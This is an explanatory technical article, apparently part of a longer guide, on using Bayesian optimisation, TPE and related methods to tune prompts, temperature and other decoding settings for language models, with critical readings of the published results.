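A GP needs a distance between configurations, which two prompt templates don't have. It is also hard to use with conditional settings, since a GPT-5.2 configuration with reasoning effort above "none" has no temperature value. *Application of Stochastic Control Algorithms for the Improvement of the Electron Injection* (2024), a thesis on tuning a particle accelerator, explains that a GP search handles this by fitting separate GPs for the conditional settings. Each GP is then fitted to fewer trials.

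The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) reverses the question. A GP predicts the score of a given configuration, while TPE models which configurations tend to appear among the good trials and which among the rest. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, sets out the procedure, which for a score to be maximised goes as follows:

1. Rank the trials by score and put the top share γ, for instance 15%, in a good group.
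2. Estimate a density l(x) from the good group and a density g(x) from the rest. For a numerical setting, each density is an average of small bell curves centred on the trials in the group, plus one broad curve that covers the whole range.
3. Draw a set of candidates from l(x) and run the one with the highest ratio l(x) / g(x).

Bayes' rule shows why the ratio makes sense. The probability that a configuration belongs in the good group is

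γ l(x) / (γ l(x) + (1 − γ) g(x)),

which rises whenever l(x) / g(x) rises. TPE is therefore a form of probability of improvement, with the score at the edge of the good group as its target. Watanabe notes that it tends to search locally as a result.

For a categorical setting, the densities can be little more than counts, so the calculation doesn't require a measure of how similar the options are. Suppose 20 trials have used four prompts, A to D, and the good group contains two trials with prompt B and one with prompt A. Of the other 17, four used A, three used B, and five each used C and D. In a simple version, each group also gets one imaginary trial spread evenly over the four prompts. Prompt B then has a density of 2.25/4 = 0.56 in the good group and 3.25/18 = 0.18 in the rest, a ratio of 3.1. The ratio is 1.3 for A and 0.2 for C and D. By the formula above, with γ at 15%, B has a 35%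 chance of a good trial and A has 19%.

The same method handles conditional settings. The search first chooses the reasoning effort, and it chooses a temperature only if the effort is "none", using densities built from trials that had a temperature. The "tree" in the name refers to this branching. Watanabe's benchmarks contained no conditional settings, so his results don't measure this advantage.

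The size of the good group affects how widely TPE explores. Watanabe compared a good group fixed at 15% of trials with one that grows with the square root of the number of trials. After 100 trials, the good group has 15 members under the fixed share and three under the square-root rule. On one test function, TPE found the best region after about 100 trials with the square-root rule but needed about 500 with the fixed share, because the larger group kept the search near early successes. A larger good group can help if several separate regions score well.

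One weakness of TPE that matters for language models is that it can miss interactions between settings. The review *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020) concluded that TPE handles conditional settings better than GPs, but that GPs do better when settings interact strongly. Temperature and top-p interact in this way. When tuning both in Optuna, a popular tuning package, it makes sense to switch on the option that estimates the densities for several settings jointly.

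TPE also has no noise term. A trial that scores well by luck joins the good group, and TPE tries more settings near it until better trials replace it. A GP can discount a lucky score, but only if its noise term is about right.

### Tuning GPT-5.2's temperature

*Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* gives a practical example of both surrogates and of a mistake in the noise term. Three master's students and a doctor assessed 723 reports from the US Food and Drug Administration's database of suspected side effects. They used the Naranjo algorithm, a ten-question checklist whose total score rates a drug's role as definite, probable, possible or doubtful. GPT-5.2 answered nine of the questions for each report and gave its reasons, and the researchers compared its answers with those of the human assessors.

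Counting all agreements equally would have been misleading. On three of the nine questions, both GPT-5.2 and the experts gave every report a zero, so no setting could have changed the result. The researchers therefore built scores that gave more weight to questions where the experts' answers varied. One of these scores, EWACS, also measured how closely the model's reasons resembled the experts'.

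Temperature made no clear difference on average. In a sweep of 100 reports at ten temperatures, the weighted agreement score ranged from 0.648 at temperature 2 to 0.695 at temperature 0.44, with no trend in between. A guided search on 100 reports, using a Gaussian process with a Matérn 5/2 kernel and probability of improvement as the acquisition function, also found no trend.

Yet the study also reports that agreement with the experts' final classification rose from 45% at temperature 0 to 72% when the search chose a temperature for each report using EWACS. This is weak evidence that tuning temperature helps, because EWACS is calculated from the experts' answers to the same report. As with pass@k, the gain depends on an oracle, so someone with a new report and no expert answers could not choose its temperature this way. Also, 45 of the 100 chosen temperatures were below 0.1, almost the same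 as the baseline, which makes it harder to attribute the 27-point gain to temperature.

### What a wrong noise term does

The mistake was to enter the noise as a standard deviation when BoTorch, the software that ran the GP, takes a variance. According to the study, entering 0.35 directly sets the noise standard deviation to about 0.59. On a score that runs from 0 to 1, the GP then treats almost every difference between trials as chance.

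The researchers repeated the search with noise standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.12. They also cut the margin in the probability of improvement from 0.3 to 0.02, because typical scores were already near 0.7 and a gain of 0.3 was unrealistic. The new runs used a different score, CWCS, which combines agreement and similarity of reasons on a scale from 0 to 1.

Temperature still had no clear effect on average CWCS, which ranged only from 0.541 to 0.564 in a new ten-temperature sweep, with a standard error of about 0.017 for each average. A search that used TPE instead of the GP also found no overall effect. Choosing a temperature for each report now gave 64% agreement when the search used the GP and 61% when it used TPE. Since the noise term, the margin and the score all changed together, we can't tell from these runs how much harm the noise error alone did. The conclusion about temperature's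 average effect is secure because it rests mainly on the sweeps, which don't depend on a surrogate.

One of the corrected experiments seems inconsistent with the flat sweep. The researchers tested 25 reports repeatedly at temperatures chosen by the search, and CWCS fell by 0.279 for each unit of temperature. They call this effect small, but over the full temperature range CWCS would fall by more than half its scale. The search itself may have produced this pattern. It chose temperatures in response to earlier scores, so easy and difficult reports could have ended up with different mixes of temperatures.

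In the worked example, the same mistake means entering the standard deviation of 0.03 where the software expects the variance, 0.0009, which sets the noise standard deviation to 0.17. The score of 0.64 at temperature 1.0 then raises the estimate there from 0.60 to only 0.603, when it should be 0.629. Expected improvement is between 0.0186 and 0.0192 at temperatures 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0, so the scores have little effect on which settings the search uses its budget to try.

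A noise term that is too small causes the opposite problem. When it is near zero, the posterior mean has to pass through every observed score. The search then treats 0.64 as the true score at temperature 1.0, and a lucky trial can keep it testing similar settings for a long time.

Repeating trials is the simplest way to choose the noise term. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) recommends roughly matching it to the scatter of repeated measurements. *Bayesian Optimization under Uncertainty for Training a Scale Parameter in Stochastic Models* (2025) used ten repeats at each setting because single runs gave unstable noise estimates and a worse GP. For a language model, repeating every trial ten times would exhaust most budgets, but ten runs of the default configuration would estimate the noise standard deviation to within about a quarter. If every trial uses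 the same questions, these runs should too, so that the noise term covers only the variation that can affect the ranking.

### Where surrogates fail

If performance barely changes across a setting's range, the surrogate has little information for choosing the next value. *ORTHOBO* (2026) lists nearly identical acquisition values across candidates as a cause of numerical instability, and the next trial may then depend on details of the software. In the GPT-5.2 study, the EWACS search started without a grid sweep and chose 45 temperatures near 0 and 50 near 2. The researchers attribute this to the search method, because probability of improvement selects the ends of the range first when the GP is flat. A reader who saw only the chosen temperatures might wrongly conclude that GPT-5.2 had two good settings. A small sweep beforehand can show that a setting has little effect, so the search can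 leave it out.

The fitted curve can also be too smooth. In *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (2024), a third of the runs on a standard six-dimensional test function overestimated its smoothness and settled on the wrong optimum, though its value of −3.20 was close to the true minimum of −3.32. According to *Diagnosing and fixing common problems in Bayesian optimization for molecule design* (2024), setting the prior standard deviation too high makes a search explore too much because the expected gains are large everywhere, and setting it too low makes the search stay near the best trials.

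Noise often varies with the setting, but a basic GP assumes it is constant. A trial that averages ten responses per question is less noisy than a trial with one, so if the number of responses is part of the search, a constant noise term gives too much weight to the single-response trials. The GP can account for this if σ_n² I in its formulas is replaced with a diagonal matrix of per-trial noise variances. The acquisition function must also account for varying noise. In Garnett's example, where noise increased across the range, expected improvement based on the highest observed score chose a trial in the noisy region, whereas noisy expected improvement favoured the region where a trial would be more informative.

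Every added setting makes the space harder to cover. In the temperature example, the range from 0 to 2 is five length scales wide, so about five evenly spaced trials would put one near every candidate. Three such settings would need 5³ = 125 trials, and five would need 3,125. A guided search doesn't have to cover the whole space, but it still needs enough trials to tell which regions are poor. Frazier puts the practical limit for most successful applications at about 20 dimensions. Giving unimportant settings long length scales reduces the problem, but the search first needs trials to find out which settings those are.

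## Searching over prompts

The prompt is one of the few settings that every provider lets users change, but searching over prompts with a Gaussian process (GP) requires some measure of the distance between them.

Counting changed letters fails as a measure of how similar two prompts are, because a tiny edit can change the score. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, accidentally misspelt the species name "versicolor" as "versicolour" in a prompt for classifying iris flowers. Llama-3-8B scored 32% with the misspelling and 41% without it. The data set has only 150 flowers, so part of that gap may be chance.

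A prompt's meaning is also an unreliable predictor of its score. In *InstructZero* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT had to name the stronger of two animals. An instruction "to find out which animal is stronger between two animals" scored 80% on 20 tuning questions, while a much clumsier sentence with the same meaning scored 100%.

Text-embedding models provide a distance between prompts. They turn each text into a list of numbers, often thousands long, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why this doesn't work well for prompts. A GP fitted to a handful of trials in thousands of dimensions predicts almost nothing. Compressing the list keeps the main differences between texts in general, which may not be the ones that affect the score. Turning the point picked by the acquisition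 function back into a prompt also usually requires training a separate decoder.

### Choosing from a fixed list

The simplest solution does without a distance. A tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) picks from a fixed list of prompts, treating the choice as a categorical setting. MIPRO, the method that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues developed, does this for programs that call a language model one or more times. One call might write a search query, for example, and another might answer from the results. MIPRO is part of DSPy, a software framework for building such programs, and works as follows:

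1. Run the program on training questions and keep the runs that score well. Their inputs and outputs become few-shot examples, grouped into several candidate sets for each call.
2. Have a language model write several candidate instructions for each call, using summaries of the data and the program and some of the examples.
3. Let TPE choose one instruction and one example set for each call, and score the combination on a small random batch of training questions.
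4. Every so often, take the combination with the highest average so far and score it on the whole training set. At the end, return the best of the combinations that had this full test.

With ten instructions and ten example sets for each of two calls, there are 10,000 combinations. MIPRO uses the version of TPE that estimates densities jointly, so it can detect an instruction that works only with certain examples. Small batches allow more trials but make each one noisier. Accuracy measured on a batch of 25 questions has a standard error of 10 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. TPE has no noise term, so the full test in step 4 is the main protection against choosing a combination that scored well by luck.

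Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven tasks with Llama-3-8B, using GPT-3.5 to write the instructions. The budget was equivalent to 20 to 50 full passes over the training questions. Average scores on separate test questions over five runs, in per cent, were:

| Task | Untuned prompt | Instructions only | Examples only (random search) | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need two articles) | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
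| HotPotQA with extra format rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| ScoNe (logic with nested negation) | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Iris | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris with the misspelling | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Heart disease (yes or no) | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Examples usually helped more than instructions. The exception was the HotPotQA variant in which the required format depended on whether the answer was a person, a date or a place, because a few examples cannot cover all the rules. The untuned score on heart disease was well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that many answers were unusable. Some of the 50-point gain on that task probably came from making answers usable rather than from better diagnosis.

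A search over a fixed list of candidates cannot use its trial results to write better ones. As a partial remedy, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used TPE to tune how GPT-3.5 wrote the instructions, including its temperature and whether it received the data summary. This raised the instructions-only score from 71.5% to 75.7% on ScoNe and from 36.8% to 39.3% on HotPotQA, but made no real difference on HoVer.

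Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, compared TPE with other optimisers for tuning the prompts of language models that judge chatbot conversations. The aim was to match human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. TPE chose which past conversations to show the judge as examples. Other optimisers had a language model rewrite the instructions or the scoring rubric, and one, SIMBA, added both rules and examples.

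No optimiser was best for both judges, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4. For GPT-5.4-nano, a small TPE search reduced the judge's error by 8% compared with the untuned prompt. The best method, which rewrote the instructions and then used TPE to choose examples, reduced it by 33%. For Gemma 4, a larger TPE search reduced the error by 39%, close to the 44% that SIMBA achieved.

The small TPE search had only nine trials to choose among up to 8,192 subsets of a pool of 13 examples, so its poor result is weak evidence against TPE. The larger search had 32 trials. The results are medians of three runs, which are too few to rank the methods with confidence.

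### Searching a vector that a model turns into an instruction

InstructZero gives the GP numbers to search and uses a second language model to turn them into text. It relies on a *soft prompt*, a list of numbers that goes into an open-weight model in the place where the numbers for ordinary tokens would go. The steps are:

1. Choose a vector of 10 numbers.
2. Multiply it by a fixed random matrix to get the thousands of numbers that make up a soft prompt.
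3. Give the soft prompt and five solved examples of the task to Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model, which writes an instruction.
4. Give that instruction to ChatGPT and record its accuracy on 20 tuning questions.
5. Refit the GP to the vectors and scores, and use expected improvement to choose the next 25 vectors.

ChatGPT receives only ordinary text, so the method works on closed models. The random matrix roughly preserves distances, so nearby vectors give nearby soft prompts.

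But similar soft prompts need not produce similar instructions, and quite different ones can produce the same instruction. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore built a kernel that also uses the instructions' effects. For two vectors p_i and p_j, it is

k(p_i, p_j) = l_iᵀ L⁻¹ S L⁻¹ l_j.

Here L is the table of ordinary kernel values between the tested vectors, and l_i lists those values between p_i and each tested vector. S records how similar ChatGPT's answers were under each pair of tested instructions, for instance the share of questions on which the answers matched. If p_i and p_j have both been tested, the formula reduces to their entry in S. For a new vector, it extrapolates from nearby tested vectors. This kernel did better than an ordinary one on nine of ten tasks. On a task that required negating sentences, accuracy was 80% with the new kernel and 39% without it.

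On all 32 of its test tasks, InstructZero matched or beat both APE, which has a language model write candidate instructions and keeps the best, and a random search over the same number of vectors. But with only 20 tuning questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the search could easily pick the wrong instruction.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) retested InstructZero in *Use Your INSTINCT* and found a smaller advantage. They ran it three times on each of 30 tasks and reported the 20 harder ones in detail. InstructZero was best or joint best on three of those 20, the same number as APE. It averaged 59% on a task that required listing a word's letters, compared with 100% in the original paper, but its score on a rhyming task rose from 46% to 100%. When results vary this much between runs, one run per task is not enough to support a claim.

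INSTINCT, their successor method, replaces the GP with a small neural network. The network's input is Vicuna's *hidden representation*, the numbers inside the model after it has processed the soft prompt and just before it writes the instruction. Two soft prompts that lead to the same instruction have similar hidden representations, even when the prompts are far apart, so the surrogate has a more useful measure of the distance between them. Lin, Wu and colleagues found that using the hidden representation helped most in the early trials, and that a network without it often caught up once there was enough data.

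INSTINCT used 40 random trials and 125 guided ones, and was best or joint best on 11 of the 20 tasks. EvoPrompt uses no surrogate and instead has a language model mutate and combine good prompts. It was best or joint best on eight tasks. Their average ranks among the five methods were close, at 2.1 and 2.25 respectively.

### Searching a space of named features

ReElicit, the method in *Embedding by Elicitation*, has a language model name the features that seem to matter and rate each prompt on them. The ratings are the coordinates that the GP searches. Each round has six steps:

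1. A language model receives the earlier prompts with their scores and proposes five alternative sets of features, each on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The model rates every earlier prompt on each feature without access to the scores.
3. For each feature set, the program tests how well a GP predicts the scores of prompts left out of the fit. It keeps the set with the smallest error.
4. A noisy version of expected improvement picks five target points in the chosen feature space.
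5. The language model writes a prompt for each target, rates its own draft, and revises it to close the largest gaps.
6. The target model runs the benchmark with each new prompt.

Feature sets usually contained two or three features. For a task about spotting sarcasm, one feature from the first round measured how explicitly the prompt listed signs of sarcasm, such as exaggeration, and another measured how much it stressed the speaker's intent. By the fifth round, one of the features gave higher values to prompts that told the model *not* to think too much about context. The GP's squared prediction error fell from 0.061 to 0.012 over those rounds. The first choice of features is based on only five scores, so a set can be chosen by luck, but the method repeats the selection every round.

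Lin, Letham and colleagues also derived a bound on what a poor set of features can cost. Suppose there is an ideal set of features in which the score varies smoothly. If a prompt is within δ of the best according to the closest approximation that the chosen features allow, then its true score is within

δ + 2BLη

of the best possible score. B and L limit how quickly the score can change as the ideal features change, and η is the largest distance between any prompt's actual coordinates and its ideal ones. Nobody can measure η, so the bound guarantees nothing for a real search. It does make clear that better optimisation reduces only δ, while the rest depends on the features.

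The experiments covered ten tasks. Two were sets of 500 questions from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions), and the other eight were sets of 250 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions with greedy decoding, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote and rated the prompts. Each search had 30 evaluations, five for the starting prompts and then five rounds of five. It received one overall score per prompt and no information about individual questions.

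The comparison methods had the same budget and the same writing model. APE wrote new prompts without using any scores. OPRO showed the model earlier prompts with their scores and requested better ones. PromptBreeder mutated and combined good prompts, and a version of TextGrad had the model criticise the best prompt before improving it. Average final scores over 30 runs, in per cent, were:

| Task | ReElicit | APE | OPRO | PromptBreeder | TextGrad |
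|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.0 | 81.8 | 83.3 | 82.7 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 59.5 | 56.8 | 50.8 | 51.6 |
| True/false logic expressions | 76.8 | 71.9 | 65.0 | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 55.1 | 51.4 | 52.4 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 55.1 | 52.7 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 55.4 |
| Mean of all ten tasks | 58.8 | 57.3 | 56.8 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

ReElicit had the highest score, or one statistically indistinguishable from it, on all ten tasks. In pairs of runs on the same task, it matched or beat each rival 78% to 85% of the time. But the margins were small. It beat APE by 1.5 points on average, and about a third of that came from the logic expressions. Every method was scored on the questions that guided the search, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

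### Surrogate or writer?

In all these methods, a language model writes the candidates and a surrogate helps choose among them. To find out how much the surrogate contributes, researchers can keep the language model and choose among its candidates at random.

Choosing ReElicit's target points at random in the feature space lowered its final score by 0.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.0). On a 250-question task, that is a difference of fewer than two correct answers. The random version would still lead APE by about 0.8 points on average, so roughly half of ReElicit's advantage over APE doesn't depend on the acquisition function. Skipping the revision of drafts lowered the score slightly more, by 0.9 points. Keeping the first feature set throughout lowered it by 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

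However, even the random version uses past scores. When Llama 3.3 70B writes a prompt, it receives earlier prompts labelled as top or bottom performers, with instructions to combine the best patterns. The 0.7 points are therefore the gain from guided choice when the writer already uses the scores. The surrogate might help more if the writer had no access to them.

MIPRO's results support the same conclusion. Random search over example sets raised scores above the untuned prompt by 6.3 points on ScoNe, 9.7 on HotPotQA and 11.9 on HoVer. Using TPE to choose the example sets added another 2.0, 0.4 and 0.4 points, but only the gain on ScoNe was statistically significant. When only the instructions were optimised, a version of OPRO with no surrogate beat MIPRO on ScoNe and HotPotQA and came within a point of it on HoVer.

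InstructZero reported the largest benefit from guided search, with gains of at least 20% over random vectors on many tasks. This is plausible because Vicuna never receives any scores, so feedback can reach it only through the choice of vector. But the unstable results in the retest make the size of the benefit uncertain. The paper also reports that ChatGPT scored 0% on adding two numbers when Vicuna wrote the instruction from a hand-written prompt, and 100% after the search. This is weaker evidence for guided search because it compares a single attempt with the best of many, and random vectors would also have had many attempts.

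Studies of other optimisation problems also find that language models are good at proposing candidates. *Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (2025) compared a language model's proposals with points drawn at random or by TPE. The language model's proposals were better on average and reached good regions sooner, although every method eventually found strong candidates. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026), an AI agent without access to the surrogate software sometimes wrote its own Bayesian optimisation loop, so withholding the software doesn't guarantee that an agent works without a surrogate.

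For someone with about 30 trials and a strong writing model, this evidence favours working on the candidates first. A surrogate is more useful when the writing model gets no feedback or when the candidates combine in too many ways to test, as in a program with several model calls.

### Tuning prompts and decoding settings together

Most prompt searches keep the decoding settings fixed, so the best prompt they find may not be the best under other settings. ReElicit always used greedy decoding, and *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (2024) ran all three of its models at a temperature of 0.5.

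Suppose a short prompt scores 60% at temperature 0 and 58% at 0.8, while a prompt that requests several lines of reasoning scores 57% at temperature 0 and 66% at 0.8. A search that starts with the short prompt at temperature 0 and alternates between changing the prompt and changing the temperature stays at 60%, because either change alone lowers the score. A search that changes both at once can find the combination that scores 66%.

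*COMPAS* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such interactions on 880 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using two DeepSeek models. The best score was 64.3% when only the prompt changed, 64.9% when only the decoding settings changed, and 72.2% when both changed. There are many more joint configurations than prompts or decoding settings alone, so the best joint score is more likely to be inflated by luck. The 72.2% is also hard to reconcile with another result on the same problems, where the best single configuration scored 53.4% and the default 54.1%.

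Their test on 175 newer problems, which the search had not used, is better evidence. In their method, COMPAS, a language model reads the failures and proposes changes to the prompt, temperature, top-p and frequency penalty together, so the search needs no surrogate. COMPAS also uses separate configurations for different types of problem. The full method scored 52.8%, compared with 46.3% when the decoding settings were fixed and 41.7% when the prompt was fixed. These are single runs with confidence intervals of about 7 points either way, so the order of the scores is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps.

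Much of the gain probably came from fixing the output format. Over five runs, COMPAS beat the next-best method by 6.8 points, and almost all of that came from 17 easy problems that required a function instead of a complete program. COMPAS averaged 98% on those problems, and no other method averaged more than 31%. But every method scored at least 98% on the easy problems that required a complete program, which suggests that the other methods were returning code in the wrong form when a function was required. Correcting the prompt or the answer checker might have recovered most of those points without a joint search.

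A larger search space doesn't guarantee a better result either. EcoTune, one of the competing methods, could change the same settings with the same token budget, but averaged 40.8% over the five runs, compared with 41.4% for the default. The best settings also depend on the model. In another test, the same change to prompt and decoding raised one DeepSeek model's score from 76.3% to 77.2% and lowered the other's from 74.0% to 72.1%.

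Bayesian optimisation can search over prompts and sampling settings together in two ways. TPE can treat the prompt as a categorical setting alongside a continuous temperature, as long as it estimates their densities jointly. A GP can take temperature and top-p as inputs along with ReElicit's two or three prompt features, for a total of four or five dimensions. Lin, Letham and colleagues did not test this second approach, and 30 trials may be too few for it.

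Some reasoning models make a joint search impossible. DeepSeek's V4 models ignore the decoding settings in thinking mode, so Gong and colleagues had to turn thinking off to tune those settings. Turning thinking off may lower performance by more than tuning can recover, so a search should also include trials with thinking on that vary only the prompt and the remaining settings.

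## Tuned settings compared with defaults

The largest reported gains over default settings come from searches that change the prompt, decoding settings, token limit and number of responses together, and most of that improvement comes from the extra responses. When the tuned and default configurations use the same number of tokens, tuning usually adds only a few percentage points.

### How EcoOptiGen searches

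Wang, Liu and Awadallah (2023) described their paper, *Cost-Effective Hyperparameter Optimization for Large Language Model Generation Inference*, as the first systematic study of tuning these settings together. They used their program, EcoOptiGen, to tune the settings for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models.

EcoOptiGen works within two budgets. The inference budget limits the average number of tokens per question, counting both the prompt and the responses. The optimisation budget limits the total tokens for the whole search. In most experiments, the inference budget was 1,000 tokens and the optimisation budget was 1 million. A trial on 20 tuning questions that averages 1,000 tokens per question uses 20,000 tokens, so 1 million tokens is enough for 50 such trials.

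The default search space contains:

- the model and the prompt template, each from a list;
- a token limit between 100 and 1,000;
- either a temperature or a top-p value between 0 and 1, but never both;
- between 1 and 100 responses per question.

The searcher, BlendSearch, uses Bayesian optimisation to propose starting points and local search to try random changes around each one. It runs several local searches and keeps adjusting which of them gets priority.

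Many configurations in this space cost far too much. One with 100 responses of 500 tokens each would use 50,000 tokens per question, so a single trial on 20 questions would consume the entire optimisation budget. EcoOptiGen gives a score of zero to any configuration that exceeds the inference budget, and it tries to detect these cheaply, a step called pruning:

1. Compare the new configuration with earlier trials of the same model and prompt. If one of them went over budget with no more responses and no higher a token limit, skip the new configuration.
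2. Otherwise, start with a number of responses that earlier trials have shown to be affordable, and keep doubling it until it reaches the intended number.
3. At each number of responses, run one question, then two, four, eight, 16 and finally all 20. Stop as soon as the average cost is clearly over budget.

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, step 3 stops the trial if the average is above 1,100 tokens after one question, 1,046 after four or 1,012 after 16. The early limits are strict, so one unusually long first answer can eliminate a good configuration. But EcoOptiGen completed 2 to 27 times as many trials as the same search without pruning.

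### How much came from extra responses

Wang, Liu and Awadallah tested EcoOptiGen on two sets of programming problems (APPS and HumanEval), the easiest level of MATH (competition mathematics) and XSum (one-sentence summaries of news articles). They used 20 tuning questions for each task, or 60 for XSum, and scored the chosen configuration on separate questions. The default settings came from HELM, a benchmark suite that publishes its settings for every task, although they shortened HELM's prompts for APPS and MATH to save tokens. The scores, from 0 to 1, were:

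| Configuration | APPS | HumanEval | MATH | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM settings | 0.03 | 0.465 | 0.378 | 0.140 |
| Tuned, at HELM's inference budget | 0.05 | 0.521 | 0.414 | 0.144 |
| HELM settings with extra responses | 0.03 | 0.701 | 0.403 | 0.140 |
| Tuned without pruning | 0 | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.136 |
| Tuned with EcoOptiGen | 0.05 | 0.792 | 0.771 | 0.144 |

On every task except XSum, a question counted as solved if any response was right. This oracle score, pass@k, rises with the number of responses even if nothing else changes, so the rise from 0.465 to 0.792 on HumanEval may overstate the benefit of tuning.

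To show how much this matters, the third row of the table keeps HELM's settings but adds enough responses to use as many tokens as the tuned configuration. On HumanEval, this alone raised the score to 0.701, which is 72% of the total gain. The remaining nine points amount to 13 of the 144 test problems. Solving those may not require a search either, because HELM's settings used a temperature of 0.2, which Chen and colleagues had found too low when sampling many responses.

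On MATH, the same comparison is misleading about the value of tuning, because HELM's temperature was 0 and the extra responses were almost copies of the first. They raised the score only from 0.378 to 0.403, far below the tuned 0.771. Sampling with some randomness could have produced much of the tuned settings' gain without any search. If every problem had a 38% chance of a correct response, at least one of three independent responses would be correct on 76% of problems. Real problems vary in difficulty, so more responses would be needed, but the search chose 26, at temperature 1, with a 2,000-token budget.

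The fairest comparison is at HELM's inference budget, where tuning added 5.6 points on HumanEval and 3.6 on MATH. Some of this gain may still come from generating more responses, since a shorter prompt or a lower token limit leaves tokens for them.

Pruning mattered greatly on HumanEval, where the search without it scored 0.493, well below the 0.701 from generating more responses with the untuned settings. On MATH, pruning made no real difference. None of the comparisons replaced BlendSearch with random search, so the study doesn't show whether the Bayesian part of the method helped.

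Tuning hardly changed the score on XSum. Users would get a single summary, so the software generated several and kept the one with the highest average log-probability. Wang, Liu and Awadallah suggest that this way of choosing a summary does not match the benchmark's measure of quality, which counts word pairs shared with a reference summary.

A later experiment used majority vote on algebra problems from MATH. The search ran separately for each difficulty level and could choose between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. On level 2 it chose GPT-3.5-turbo, which scored 92%, compared with 70% for GPT-4 at its default settings. Tuned GPT-4 scored 56% on level 4 and 35% on level 5, compared with 44% and 20% at its default settings. These gains are more realistic because majority vote needs no oracle, but voting probably accounts for part of them. A fairer baseline would have applied majority vote to GPT-4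 at its default settings too.

### Search budgets and model rankings

Tuned settings usually scored higher with a larger inference budget. When the budget rose from 500 to 2,000 tokens per question, the tuned score rose from 0.653 to 0.819 on HumanEval and from 0.398 to 0.863 on MATH.

On APPS, the score fell from 0.10 to 0.07 when the inference budget rose from 1,500 to 2,000 tokens. Wang, Liu and Awadallah suspected that each trial now used more tokens, so the same optimisation budget allowed too few trials. They doubled the optimisation budget to 2 million tokens, which raised the number of trials from 86 to 165, and the score rose to 0.12.

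The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With 300 test problems, the difference between two scores this low would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the initial fall could be due to chance. The tuning set was also too small for such a hard task. A configuration that solves 10% of problems would solve about two of the 20 tuning problems, so many configurations would tie or differ by one problem.

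Tuning also changed which GPT-3.5 model came first on three of the four tasks:

| Task | Best model under HELM's settings, with tuned score | Best model after tuning, with tuned score |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | code-davinci-002 (0.07) | text-davinci-003 (0.21) |
| HumanEval | code-davinci-002 (0.819) | text-davinci-003 (0.861) |
| MATH | text-davinci-003 (0.863) | text-davinci-003 (0.863) |
| XSum | text-davinci-002 (0.144) | code-davinci-002 (0.198) |

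The HumanEval change comes from six problems out of 144, which is within the noise. The differences on APPS and XSum are proportionally much larger. But the scoring on the programming tasks changed along with the settings. HELM ranked the models on single responses, while the tuned ranking gave credit if any of several responses worked. A model whose responses vary more can gain from that change even if its typical response is worse.

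### The headroom in temperature and top-p

The gains are much smaller when the number of responses stays fixed and only temperature and top-p change. *The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to estimate their size. Its method, AutoDeco, lets a model set a new temperature and top-p for every token.

AutoDeco adds two small neural networks to an open-weight model. Before the model generates each token, the first network uses the model's internal state to predict a temperature, and the second uses the same state and that temperature to predict a top-p value. Both values apply only to that token. The method adds 1–2% to the running time.

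Wang, Ma and colleagues left the original model unchanged and trained only the two networks, using sampled solutions to mathematics problems that had passed a check. Training adjusts the networks to make each next token of these solutions more probable. Ordinary top-p makes this difficult because a token is either in or out, so a tiny change in top-p usually has no effect that training could follow. During training they replaced the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. If the probabilities of the ranked tokens add up to c by the time a token is reached, and c exceeds the predicted top-p value p, the method multiplies that token's probability by

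exp(−30(c − p)).

A token that is 0.1 past the threshold therefore keeps 5% of its weight.

The AutoDeco paper compares its method with greedy decoding and with what it calls default sampling, at temperature 1 and top-p 1. The scores below are average pass@1, in per cent. The mathematics average covers four competition benchmarks. The general average covers two sets of exam questions, one set of programming problems and one test of instruction following.

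| Model | Mathematics: greedy / default / AutoDeco | General: greedy / default / AutoDeco |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 44.7 / 43.9 / 47.1 | 48.4 / 46.4 / 49.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 31.8 / 35.6 / 38.2 | 33.2 / 35.7 / 37.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 54.2 / 57.4 / 57.5 | 68.8 / 69.0 / 70.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 69.9 / 69.2 / 71.2 | 67.0 / 67.6 / 67.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 55.9 / 60.8 / 62.1 | 56.6 / 58.6 / 59.4 |
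| gpt-oss-120b | 65.5 / 68.3 / 68.3 | 63.2 / 63.2 / 63.5 |

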